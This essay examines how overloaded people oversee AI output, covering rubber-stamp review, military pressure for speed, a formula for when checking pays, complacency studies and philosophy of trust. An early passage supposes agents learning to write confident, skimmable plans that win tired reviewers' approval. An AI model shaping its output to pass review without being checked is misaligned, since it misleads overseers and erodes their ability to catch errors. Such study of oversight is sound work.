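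Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents may adapt to tired overseers. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems or measure their success. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If training treats this approval as a sign of good work, the agent may learn, without anyone intending it, to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, and they give reasons to expect it but no documented case.

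Their evidence for lasting harm is suggestive, but much of it concerns people who use AI rather than supervise it. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about an engineer reviewing an agent's plan. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts of how dull and distant the work feels.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a plan. This is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, though it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also don't think the decline is inevitable. They blame it on how companies currently build and deploy agents, and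 believe that better design and working practices could prevent much of it.

### Whether someone chose the speed

It seems wrong to say that speed leaves no choice if companies could arrange the work differently. Somebody decided, for example, that the analyst would get 60 alerts an hour.

Armed forces sometimes set such goals openly. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that helps soldiers find targets and get approval to strike them. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders now hope that firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, though Probasco does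 not say that one cell would make them all.

In a January strategy memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) tells commanders that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It orders monthly reports on how quickly its main AI projects deploy systems and complete operational cycles. Much of the memorandum is about how fast to introduce AI, not how long an operator gets for each decision. But staff whose superiors measure cycle time have a reason to shorten reviews.

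*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both claims may be true, but when everything before the final decision takes seconds, the person making that decision becomes the slowest part of the process and will be under pressure to hurry.

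One reply is that the operator did not choose the pace. The analyst has no say in the length of her queue, whether a manager or a sudden wave of attacks caused it. This is a fair defence of the analyst, but her managers cannot excuse missed errors by citing a workload they created. The defence is also weaker for a developer who decides to run five agents at once and then can't follow them, unless his employer expects that much output from him.

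The other reply is that the people who set the pace can't choose it freely either, because their rivals may go faster. The starkest version of this argument is in a May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. It argues that as long as a person has to make the decision, the whole process runs at human speed, however quickly AI gathers the information. An enemy who lets machines decide could act many times faster. Computer security is the best example. According to an industry tracker cited in the piece, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to review each repair may therefore be too late.

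The same piece concedes that human review under these conditions tends to become rubber-stamping, which takes time without adding safety. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, agrees that short decision windows have this effect. It adds that as armed forces commit to buying autonomous systems, it becomes harder to restore the conditions in which humans can keep pace. A commander may therefore inherit a tempo that his predecessors chose and that he cannot easily slow.

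Rivals limit the choice more in some situations than in others. In missile defence, a few seconds may decide who survives, and Talbert accepts that machines may have to act before people can. A planned strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow leaves more time for people to decide. The piece in The Cipher Brief also limits its argument to certain decisions in certain environments. The Department of War's memorandum describes military AI as a race in which the United States already has a lead, so the country can presumably give up some of that lead to allow time for checking.

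The pressure to move fast is real for each side, but it comes from choices both are making, since each may be speeding up partly in response to the other. If each side cuts its reviews because it expects the other to do so, both may end up with less checking than either wanted. Neither can safely slow down alone, but they could slow down together if each could verify that the other had done so.

Removing controls may not even make a force faster. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that a commander who cannot limit what an autonomous system may do cannot field it with confidence. However, the controls the article recommends govern what a system is allowed to do, so they might make the system safer without giving an operator more time to examine each output.

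Bainbridge thought that when a failure develops within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond, engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Not building a system may leave an army at a serious disadvantage against a capable enemy, but most employers are not in that position. The threat of intruders limits how long the bank's alerts can wait, but the bank chooses how many analysts to employ. Five analysts could check all 60 alerts within the hour and cut the errors that get through from 2.0 to about 0.5. If the bank employs only one, its managers have decided, perhaps correctly, that the other four would cost more than the errors they would catch.

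## The view that accepting unchecked output is often reasonable

When the bank's managers decide how many analysts to employ, they weigh the cost of checking against the errors it would catch. An analyst can reason the same way about a single alert. People routinely accept other information unchecked, such as a pharmacist's word about a dose or a calculator's answer to a long division, and nobody calls them biased. On this view, accepting an output unchecked is often what a careful person would do, sometimes even when she has time to check it.

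### When a check is worth making

Suppose an operator has to decide whether to check one output. Let *e* be the chance that the output is wrong and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. If she accepts the output unchecked, her expected loss is e·L.

If she checks it, there is a chance *d* that she corrects a wrong output, which reduces the expected loss from the system's errors to e·(1 − d)·L. But there is also a chance *f* that the check leads her to overturn an output that was right, which adds (1 − e)·f·L. The check itself costs *c*, which includes her time and any delay to other cases. Checking is worthwhile if these three amounts add up to less than e·L, which means:

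e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·L > c

The first term is her expected gain from correcting errors, and the second is her expected loss from changing right answers to wrong ones.

Suppose a program is wrong 2% of the time, a user's check corrects 70% of its errors, a wrong decision costs $1,000 and a check costs $10. If she never overturned a right output, each check would save an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000 = $14, so she should check everything. But if checking leads her to overturn 1% of right outputs, she loses an average of 0.98 × 0.01 × 1,000 = $9.80 per check. The net saving falls to $4.20, less than the $10 cost of checking, so she should accept the output unchecked.

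Even a 1% rate of wrongful overrides matters, because it applies to the 98% of outputs that are right, while her skill at correcting errors helps only with the other 2%. With these figures, checking is worthwhile only if the program is wrong more than about 2.8% of the time. Below about 1.4%, checking does more harm than good even if it takes no time or effort.

The example assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, but at the bank they probably don't. Closing an alert about a real intrusion might cost $1,000, while passing a harmless one to the response team might waste $100. Wrongful overrides would then cost only $0.98 per check and the net saving would be about $13, so she should check after all. The rule therefore favours acceptance when the system is accurate and wrongful overrides are expensive, or when checks are slow or unreliable, but not in general.

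Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop a fuller model of the same choice. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result, and she picks the option that is best for her. Their formula for the gain from checking resembles the one above but leaves out wrongful overrides. They prove that workers with no bias or mistaken beliefs about the AI can still skip checks, and that this can leave their employer worse off.

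This happens because the worker and the employer have different amounts to lose. Suppose that wrongful overrides never occur, and that a missed intrusion costs the bank $1,000 but gets the analyst into trouble with her manager that is as bad for her as losing $500. A check is then worth $14 to the bank and $7 to her. If she values the effort of checking at $10, she will skip a check that the bank would want her to make. Her choice is rational, but the customers whose accounts she was protecting could fairly complain.

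Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change which way of working is best for her. Two analysts with almost equal skill might therefore work very differently, and a manager could be wrong to call one diligent and the other lazy.

### Overturning a right answer

Wrongly overriding an automated system can cause great harm. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried AEGIS, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS worked correctly and identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending, and the ship fired.

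Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They write that the crew "rejected this output", but the earlier brief they cite for this says only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Misreading a display is different from distrusting it, and the US Navy's investigation favoured something closer to misreading. It suggested that stress and fixation had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. They had some reason to expect one, because their ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

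The rule is the same whether the crew acts out of distrust or confusion, because the term *f* covers every case in which a person turns a right output into a wrong decision. It is likely to be higher when people are frightened and hurried, which is when human control seems most important. Extra people don't necessarily help. The Navy involves several trained sailors in identifying each aircraft, even when AEGIS could do it alone.

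The Vincennes case supports the claim that refusing a machine's output can be disastrous, but it can't show how often people make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues discuss it alongside the US Army's Patriot missile crews, who trusted their system too readily in 2003 and fired on friendly aircraft. AEGIS also gave the Vincennes crew readings, not advice to hold fire, so even a crew that accepted every reading would still have had to decide whether to fire.

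### What overload does to the cost of checking

The cost of a check depends on what else the operator could do with the time. If the program has a 5% chance of being wrong about an alert, and the other figures are the same as in the first example, a check saves an average of $35 in corrected errors and loses $9.50 in wrongful overrides, for a net saving of $25.50. In a quiet hour the check costs $10 of the analyst's time, so she should make it.

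In a busy hour, she could spend the same five minutes on an alert about a possible stolen password, where the program is wrong 10% of the time. Checking that alert saves $70 − $9 = $61. Checking the first alert would now mean giving up that $61, so she should accept the first alert unchecked, even though the alert and the program are the same as before.

Anyone who receives enough AI output has to choose which of it to check. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* estimates how long staff would need to read everything that Anthropic's AI model Claude writes for them. It gives 26 hours a week in legal, policy and trust work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, although a week has only 168 hours. Checking takes longer than reading, so an engineer in that position has to accept some output unchecked.

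Overload also makes each check less reliable. Suppose the analyst decides after a one-minute glance, which corrects only 10% of errors and leads her to overturn 1% of correct outputs. If the program is wrong 2% of the time, the glance saves $2 per output on average but loses $9.80. A hurried review can therefore be worse than none, unless the operator uses it only to catch obvious errors.

The rule takes the workload as given, so it can show that the analyst chose well among her options but not that she had decent options. Even if it was reasonable for her to accept the output unchecked, the workload may have forced her to.

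### Complacent by what standard?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, used similar reasoning in *Attention and complacency* (2000) to question research on complacency. Experimenters had often taken missed faults as evidence that operators were complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued that a person can look at only one display at a time, and a fault may appear on another, so even someone who divides her attention in the best possible way will miss some faults.

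To show that an operator was complacent, an investigator first has to work out how often an ideal operator would look at each display, given how often it goes wrong, how much a missed fault matters and what else needs attention. The investigator then has to show that the real operator looked less often. Moray later called monitoring *complacent* if it falls short of the ideal, *eutectic* if it matches it and *sceptical* if it exceeds it. Moray and Inagaki also disliked that calling an operator complacent assigns blame to the operator. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as saying that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

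In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to build the missing benchmark. They had run a flight simulation in which 24 people steered with a joystick, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. An automated system usually corrected faults on the gauges, and participants had to correct the ones it missed. The share of faults it corrected stayed at 87.5% for some participants and 56.25% for others, and alternated between the two for the rest. Participants whose system stayed at 87.5% missed the largest share of its failures and looked at the gauges least. Researchers had called people complacent in 1993 on the basis of a similar experiment.

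Bagheri and Jamieson then measured how people's performance on each task depended on how often they looked at it, and calculated the best way to divide attention. An ideal operator would look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, whichever system she had. Three of the four groups departed significantly from the ideal, including the group with the constantly unreliable system. The group with the constantly reliable system did worst, but all the groups tended to improve over time. Bagheri and Jamieson think the improvement counts against complacency as the explanation, presumably because complacent people would watch less as they grew more confident. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance, so the argument is suggestive at best.

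Surprisingly, the model's ideal operator would watch a reliable system as closely as an unreliable one, because the model measures the share of failures an operator misses. Of the 16 faults in every ten minutes, the reliable system left two uncorrected and the unreliable one left seven. In the model, missing both of the two counts as much as missing all seven. If each missed failure counted equally, as in the checking rule, an ideal operator would watch the reliable system less, and some of the supposedly poor monitoring would be reasonable.

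This supports Moray and Inagaki, since nobody can say who was complacent without first deciding how much each kind of miss matters. But people who defend operators need the same benchmark. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants spread their attention about equally over displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. This would be close to ideal if only the share of missed failures mattered, and a mistake if every failure counted equally. Either way, the participants don't seem to have adjusted their checks to the error rate, so an operator's acceptance may fit the rule without her having reasoned her way to it.

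The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance describes, suggests dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether the person failed to see a risk or saw it and tolerated it. In terms of the rule, an operator who fails to see the risk has the wrong value for *e*. One who tolerates it may have the right value but believe that the stakes are lower, or checking more burdensome, than critics think. More information about the system might help the first operator but would do little for the second.

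### Deferring to a better judge

Philosophers have defended a similar view about when it is rational to take another person's word. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig begins by noting that people believe many things without having the evidence themselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that such a belief can be rational if the believer has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it. He discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment that none of them could have done alone. If each had insisted on verifying everything personally, none of them would have known the result. He concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

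The analyst can meet Hardwig's condition if an audit has found the program nearly always right about alerts like the one she is handling. Most patients know less than that about their doctor's record. It is less clear that a program has reasons as a physicist does, but the analyst could say that its record gives her a reason of her own to accept its output.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to work out for themselves what those reasons require. He called this the *normal justification thesis*. An arbitrator who knows the trade better than the two merchants in dispute would pass this test.

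Raz adds that an authority's directive replaces a person's own assessment of the case, rather than being one more consideration for her to weigh. There is a good argument for this, although it sounds servile. If the analyst follows the program only when she agrees with it, she will make the same decisions she would have made without it. If the program is right more often than she is, she can benefit only by sometimes following it when she disagrees.

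She can still refuse some recommendations. Raz points out that a large mistake may be harder to spot than a small one. A sum of thirty numbers can be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they add the numbers again. But if exactly one of the numbers is a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see the mistake immediately. People can therefore reject clearly wrong directives without redoing the reasoning that the authority was supposed to spare them. A recommendation to close the alert about the logins from Lagos and Oslo is clearly wrong in this way.

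In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's account from action to belief. She argues that a person is justified in believing something on another's authority if she judges conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. The authority's belief then replaces her own reasons. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with governing oneself, because the person has used her own judgement to decide whom to believe. Jovchevski and colleagues' radiologist could make the same argument if he has carefully concluded that the software reads such scans better than he does.

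Jennifer Lackey objects that if an authority's word replaces all of a person's other reasons, the person has no way to notice when the authority says something outrageous. A more ordinary problem is that the person may have information the authority lacks. Suppose the account's owner has just phoned the analyst to report a stolen laptop. The program's recommendation can't reflect the call, and the analyst would be foolish to ignore it. Replacing one's own reasons makes sense only if the authority has already taken them into account. An operator who has independent evidence should combine it with the recommendation.

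Raz's test also requires the authority to serve the reasons that apply to the person who follows it. If designers tuned a program to reduce the response team's workload, it might do that very well but protect customers badly. Raz also accepts that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Jovchevski and colleagues believe that decisions affecting someone's fundamental interests need a person's own judgement, though alerts triggered by forgotten passwords probably don't involve such interests.

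Someone who defers in this way fails the stricter standard that Raees and Papangelis discuss, because she can't tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones. But if she could always do that, she would hardly need the program.

### When nobody knows the error rate

All of these arguments depend on the operator knowing roughly how often the system is wrong, and the analyst seldom finds out. People can easily mistake a lack of bad news for a good record. Aerossurance describes a near miss close to Doncaster in May 2015, in which rail workers had walked back from a job along a line while trains were running. Because nothing had happened, they assumed they could safely do the same after lunch. One safe walk is very little evidence, and a month without complaints about the bank's program may not be much better, since nobody rechecks the alerts that the analyst closed.

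An audit can fill this gap. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* recommends that a person regularly review a random sample of the events a system cleared, checking them against the source data as though the system had not assessed them. Suppose the analyst does this for 300 randomly chosen alerts and finds no errors. She can then be 95% confident that such checks would find errors in fewer than 1% of alerts. Since her checks find only 70% of errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. The audit would take her 25 hours, and the required sample hardly grows with the number of alerts the program handles. A few days of careful work could therefore justify accepting the program's output on thousands of alerts without checking it, until the program or the attacks change.

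Accepting unchecked output works for someone who can tolerate a small rate of error, but not for someone who needs a particular document to be free of errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) analyses a document that is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. A reader checks some of the claims at random and passes the document if she finds no errors. To be 80% sure that a document she passes is sound, she has to check 5 claims if it contains 10, but 40 if it contains 80. To be 90% sure, she has to check 7 of the 10 or 53 of the 80. A lawyer who could lose a case over one invented citation therefore can't rely on a fixed number of spot checks as her filings get longer.

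Some checks are worth making mainly because of what they reveal about the system. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven AI models in 74 scenarios where they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios, and skipping the test was best in the other 32. The models ran 108 unneeded tests, of which 61 would have been useless even if free. The scenarios' designers set the costs, so the 42–32 split doesn't measure how often testing is worthwhile in real offices, and people may behave differently from AI models. The scenarios still show how an expensive check can be worth making if it improves many later decisions. They also show that even a cheap check can be worthless if no result would change what the operator does.

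If nobody has done an audit or can estimate the error rate, the rule can't be applied. An operator may still have to accept the output, but she can't call her reliance on it justified.

### When errors cluster or never come to light

A known error rate can also mislead, as it did the loan officer who relied on a scoring system's general record. Suppose the program is wrong on 2% of alerts overall, but 5% of alerts are unusual and it is wrong on 30% of those. Its error rate on ordinary alerts is then only about 0.5%. With the figures from the first example, checking an unusual alert saves about $203, while checking an ordinary one loses about $6 before counting the analyst's time. An analyst who relied on the average would rightly accept the ordinary alert without checking, but would also accept the unusual one, which would be a serious mistake.

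She is probably worse at checking unusual alerts too, but this doesn't change the answer much. If she corrects only 30% of the errors among them and overturns 5% of the right outputs, a check still saves $55. She needs a quick way to recognise unusual alerts, which people don't seem to do well by instinct. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which workers relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even though it was less accurate on them.

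Intruders may also look for the alerts that nobody checks. If the analyst always accepts recommendations about forgotten passwords, an attacker who learns this has a reason to make his break-in look like a forgotten password. The program's past record on such alerts would then no longer predict its future record. She should check a few at random even when the rule, applied to past data, implies that she shouldn't.

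This view is hardest to defend when nobody ever learns the right answer. A company that rejects a job applicant on an AI system's recommendation won't find out how well she would have done the job. An auditor could reread her application, but that would only add another opinion.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a partial substitute for checking recommendations from large language models. They test whether a recommendation survives changes that shouldn't affect it. They ask the same question several times, reword it (for example, by listing the options in a different order), add reasonable detail, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that fails either of the first two tests has *no warrant*. One that passes those but changes when they add detail has *conditional* warrant, one that fails only the last test has *basic*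 warrant, and one that passes all four has *strong* warrant. Software can run the tests, so an overloaded operator could read the result in seconds.

They tried this on 100 questions that each asked a model to choose between two options. Independent people also tended to agree on the recommendations with stronger warrant. This held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six. The result is encouraging, but people can agree on a wrong answer, and Vardi and Sedoc themselves distinguish warrant from truth. For example, a model that always preferred applicants from one university might pass every test.

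Failing the tests is more informative than passing them. Suppose one of two applicants is better, and a model changes its choice when someone swaps the order of their names. One of its two choices must be wrong. If this happens with 20% of pairs, the model is wrong at least 10% of the time across both orders, and the employer can use 10% as the minimum error rate in the checking rule. A model that never changes its choice could still be wrong about any number of pairs.

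## Whether reliance without a choice is trust

An analyst who closes alerts because the program has had a good audit may not trust the program at all. She may be relying on it much as a builder relies on a cable with a known breaking load. People may still say that she trusts the program, and that she *has to* trust it when her queue leaves no time for checks. Philosophers disagree about whether trust can be compulsory. Some think that people can trust only where they could have done otherwise, while others think that much of the trust in human life is not chosen.

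The answer matters to the bank because managers who treat every acceptance as a sign of trust may respond to a missed intrusion by training the analyst to trust the program less. The training will achieve little if she already thought poorly of the program and accepted its results because of the queue.

### The poisoned shop

Much of the modern debate starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier considers a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. People may have to keep buying there, but they are now suspicious. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. They no longer rely on other people's good will, though they may still count on the shopkeeper's wish for profits or on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Kant's neighbours, who supposedly used his regular habits as a clock, also relied on him without trusting him.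 They would have been disappointed if he had overslept, but he would not have let them down.

The analyst who keeps using the program after warning her manager about it is like the shopper.

The example does not show that people cannot trust what they have no choice but to use. The shoppers may have had nowhere else to buy food before the poisoning either, and they trusted the shop then. They stopped trusting it because they became suspicious, and the lack of another shop explains only why they kept buying.

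In *The Problem of Trust*, Faulkner (2017) comes closer to making choice a condition of trust. He says that reliance can be forced, whereas trust involves being willing to rely on someone, an idea he takes from Bernard Williams. A trusting person also forgoes precautions. She leaves her diary on the desk where her partner will see it, or doesn't ask a second mechanic for a quote. An analyst with a minute per alert also takes few precautions, but she hasn't forgone them, because she has no time to take more.

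Even so, a person can be willing to rely on something without having an alternative. No passenger can leave a plane in mid-air, but one who sleeps through the flight seems willing to rely on the pilot, while one who grips the armrest does not. The bank could test the analyst's willingness by giving her ten minutes per alert for a week. If she began opening the login records, she had probably been accepting unchecked recommendations unwillingly. If she still left them closed, the queue would not fully explain why she had been skipping them, though she might be acting from habit rather than trust.

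### Confidence and trust

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argues that trust requires alternatives. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000, first published in 1988), he separates trust from *confidence*. People have confidence when they expect things to go well and do not consider doing anything else, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They have trust when they choose one course over another although somebody may let them down, as when parents leave a new babysitter alone with their child instead of staying at home. Luhmann adds that trust is needed only where the possible damage exceeds the advantage sought, so that people would regret their choice if things went badly.

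Confidence and trust also differ in where people put the blame. When confidence fails, people blame something outside themselves, but when trust fails, they have to consider whether they chose badly. Suppose the analyst closes an alert on the program's recommendation, and the alert turns out to have been a real intrusion. She probably had confidence in the program if her first thought is that it failed, but she was trusting it if she thinks she should never have accepted the recommendation.

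Two analysts with identical queues could therefore differ in whether they have trust or confidence, because that depends on how each sees her situation. Luhmann says that people can regard a visit to the doctor either as unavoidable confidence in the medical system or as a risky choice of their own. Confidence can turn into trust when people discover that they can avoid the relationship. Trust can also turn into confidence, as when voters decide that they cannot really influence politicians by voting. If the bank let each analyst pass ten alerts per shift to a colleague, she would have to decide which ones to keep, and accepting a recommendation might become trust.

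Luhmann sets a low standard for what counts as an alternative, since people can avoid the risk of trusting if they are willing to give up the advantages that go with it. The analyst could do that by resigning, though this may not be an acceptable alternative in the sense that matters for coercion.

The analyst who has complained to her manager has neither confidence nor trust in the program, in Luhmann's sense of those terms. She expects it to fail, and she isn't choosing to take a risk on it. Luhmann comes closest to describing her when he discusses economic and political systems that nobody can opt out of. He writes that a person who lacks confidence in such a system "can only feel unhappy and complain about it."

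### "No choice but to trust"

Other philosophers write as though people could have no option but to trust. According to *A Free Choice to Trust*, Onora O'Neill suggests that in routine situations, such as getting on a bus or buying food from a street vendor, we may often have no choice but to trust. Philip Pettit suggests that we "may have no option but to make [trust] manifest." The essay discusses whether this is really trust, and its subtitle refers to a "necessary requirement for freedom of choice" in trust between people.

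Pettit's wording can be read as a narrower claim than O'Neill's. A person makes trust manifest by acting as a trusting person would, and she could be forced to act that way even if she is deeply suspicious.

Pettit's own theory, as Faulkner sets it out, also gives a reason to care about choice. By relying on someone, a person can show that she thinks well of him. He is likely to want to keep her good opinion, so he has a reason not to let her down. She may therefore have a reason to trust him even if she knows nothing about his character. Faulkner objects that other interests may outweigh his wish for her good opinion. A further problem arises when she has no choice, because her reliance then shows very little about what she thinks of him. A bus driver learns nothing about his reputation from passengers who have no other way to get to work. Likewise, if everyone at the bank knows that the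 analyst has to click, her clicks don't show that she thinks well of the program's makers.

### Trust that nobody chose

Baier also gives the main argument against making choice a condition of trust. She thinks that an infant's trust in its parents is real, even though it depends on them completely and cannot go elsewhere, and that later forms of trust grow out of it. The infant never decides to trust. It accepts food and lets its parents come close until something destroys its confidence in them. Baier designed her account to allow for unconscious trust and for trust that is conscious but unchosen.

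She argues that moral philosophers neglected such cases because they were preoccupied with contracts between free and roughly equal adults. For most of history, she points out, women did not freely choose their most important relationships, including those with husbands and fellow workers. If trust required a choice, much of what held those households together would not count as trust.

Adults with plenty of options don't simply choose to trust either. Baier argues that most of us cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. We either trust the speaker already or need a reason to. She makes an exception for promises, which allow strangers to trust each other on a limited matter for a limited time.

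To say that someone has "no choice but to trust" therefore seems to confuse reliance, which is an action, with trust, which is an attitude. People can choose or be forced to rely on something. They cannot simply choose to trust it, even when they have many options, so it is hard to see why losing those options should make trust impossible. The analyst's queue may force her to rely on the program without determining what she thinks of it, and a colleague with the same queue may trust it completely. Luhmann would disagree, because he ties trust to risky decisions and holds that someone with nothing to decide has at most confidence. But his view has trouble accounting for the infant, whose attitude to its parents looks like a central case of trust.

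Karen Jones's 1996 account describes an attitude of this unchosen kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones holds that a person can trust her neighbour to return garden tools without believing that he will, provided she is optimistic about it. Jones describes this optimism as a feeling, rather than a belief, about the other person's good will and competence. It comes with an expectation that he will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes her as saying that trust "gives rise to selective interpretation", which leaves the trusting person open to being fooled.

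An analyst might feel something like this optimism about her program and explain away a strange login as an employee on holiday. Her lack of choice could even produce the feeling, since it is unpleasant to spend eight hours a day relying on something one thinks is bad. In her *Trust* lectures, Baier (1991) describes people who only pretend to trust, sometimes even to themselves. In an earlier essay, she suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. The analyst's good opinion of the program fails this test if it would collapse as soon as she saw that she held it to get through the day.

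Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that doesn't require a choice and can be directed at things as well as people. To trust something in this sense is to stop questioning whether it can do its job. A climber stops thinking about whether her rope will hold, and someone with an online calendar simply goes to the events it lists. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, explains that this attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will do what it should with a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. People need this kind of attitude because their minds are limited, and anyone who kept testing her rope, her calendar and the floor would have no attention left for anything else.

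On Nguyen's account, the analyst who stopped thinking about the program some time ago trusts it, whether or not she had a choice. The analyst who complains to her manager accepts just as many recommendations, but she does not trust the program in Nguyen's sense, because she still questions whether the recommendations are right and only lacks the time to find out.

Viehoff reports a difficulty for Nguyen's account from another philosopher, Gordon: people sometimes seem to trust what they monitor. An analyst might think highly of the program and still recheck a random sample of its decisions every month. Nguyen's account can perhaps accommodate her if she questions the program on the day of the audit and stops questioning it for the rest of the month.

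### Why needing to trust is not enough

Even if trust need not be chosen, there is something odd about trusting *because* one has no choice. Hieronymi (2008) explains why in *The Reasons of Trust*, arguing that people's reasons for trusting someone to do something concern whether that person is trustworthy in the matter. Trust may also be useful, kind or necessary, but this shows only that it would be good to trust the person and is no evidence that they will do what they are supposed to do.

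Hieronymi defends what she calls a purist's notion of trust, on which a person trusts someone to do something only to the extent that she trustingly believes he will do it. People cannot believe something for reasons that they do not take to bear on whether it is true. The need to trust someone to do something has no bearing on whether he will do it, so it cannot be a reason for full trust. The more a person has to depend on that need to overcome her doubts, the less she trusts him.

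Richard Holton had argued for the opposite view with an exercise from drama classes, in which someone closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. He thought she could decide to trust them while quite uncertain that they would catch her. Hieronymi answers that the person falling might conclude that they will catch her, in which case she fully trusts them and can dismiss any remaining fear as irrational. Or she might reach no conclusion and fall anyway, perhaps for the good of the group, which Hieronymi calls *entrusting* herself to them. Her fear is then reasonable, because she doesn't know whether they will catch her.

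Hieronymi also imagines a man who has agreed to meet a woman for dinner. He hears that all her friends are celebrating elsewhere that night, and goes to the restaurant doubting that she will come. When she does, he tells her about his doubts. She could fairly complain that he hadn't trusted her, even though he turned up.

The analyst's queue is the sort of reason Hieronymi has in mind. It gives the analyst a good reason to click "accept" but no reason to believe the recommendation, which is as likely to be right when she has ten minutes as when she has one. If she has doubts and accepts only because of the queue, she entrusts the bank's network to the program without trusting it. Hieronymi accepts that people can be fully justified in entrusting something when they would not be justified in feeling confident, so this need not be a criticism of the analyst.

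People's need for a thing is sometimes linked to its reliability. Governments inspect lifts because millions of people have to use them, and a passenger who knows this has some reason to believe that a lift is safe. Her evidence is the inspection rather than her need to reach the ninth floor. The analyst needs the program because the bank employs so few people, and she can't infer anything about the program's accuracy from that.

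A better counterexample is what philosophers call *therapeutic trust*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend their teenager the car, believing that he may well abuse their trust but hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. Many would call this trust, though Hieronymi's purist would call it entrusting. Either way, the parents' reason does not apply at the bank, because the analyst's show of faith in the program will not make it more reliable.

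Hieronymi raises a different problem, which is that belief based only on evidence isn't trust. If a friend accused of an error says she is innocent, she wants people to believe *her*. Someone who merely calculates that she is probably telling the truth is treating her like a good thermometer. If he is wrong, he may be disappointed, but she has not betrayed him. The analyst who relies on an audit treats the program in much the same way. Her reliance has better support than anyone else's at the bank, but by this standard it still isn't trust. She loses nothing by not trusting the program in this sense, because it is far more like a thermometer than a friend.

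### Whether anyone can trust a program

Several philosophers think that nobody can trust a program, whether or not they have a choice. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) considers three accounts of trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have emotions, and normative accounts require it to be responsible for its actions. Ryan argues that AI meets neither requirement. He accepts that AI meets the requirements of the rational account, but he thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise argues that medical AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

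The older accounts mostly agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones as holding that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", but the artificial agents she mentions are firms and government bodies. Baier compares a mother who will reliably attack anyone who endangers her child to "a well-programmed robot", and says that trustworthiness is more than such reliability. Trusting someone involves letting her decide how best to look after one's interests and being willing to wait and see how she has done it.

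If these philosophers are right, the analyst's lack of choice makes no difference to whether she trusts the program, because she would not be trusting it even if she had all day for each alert. She might still trust the people who built it or the manager who bought it.

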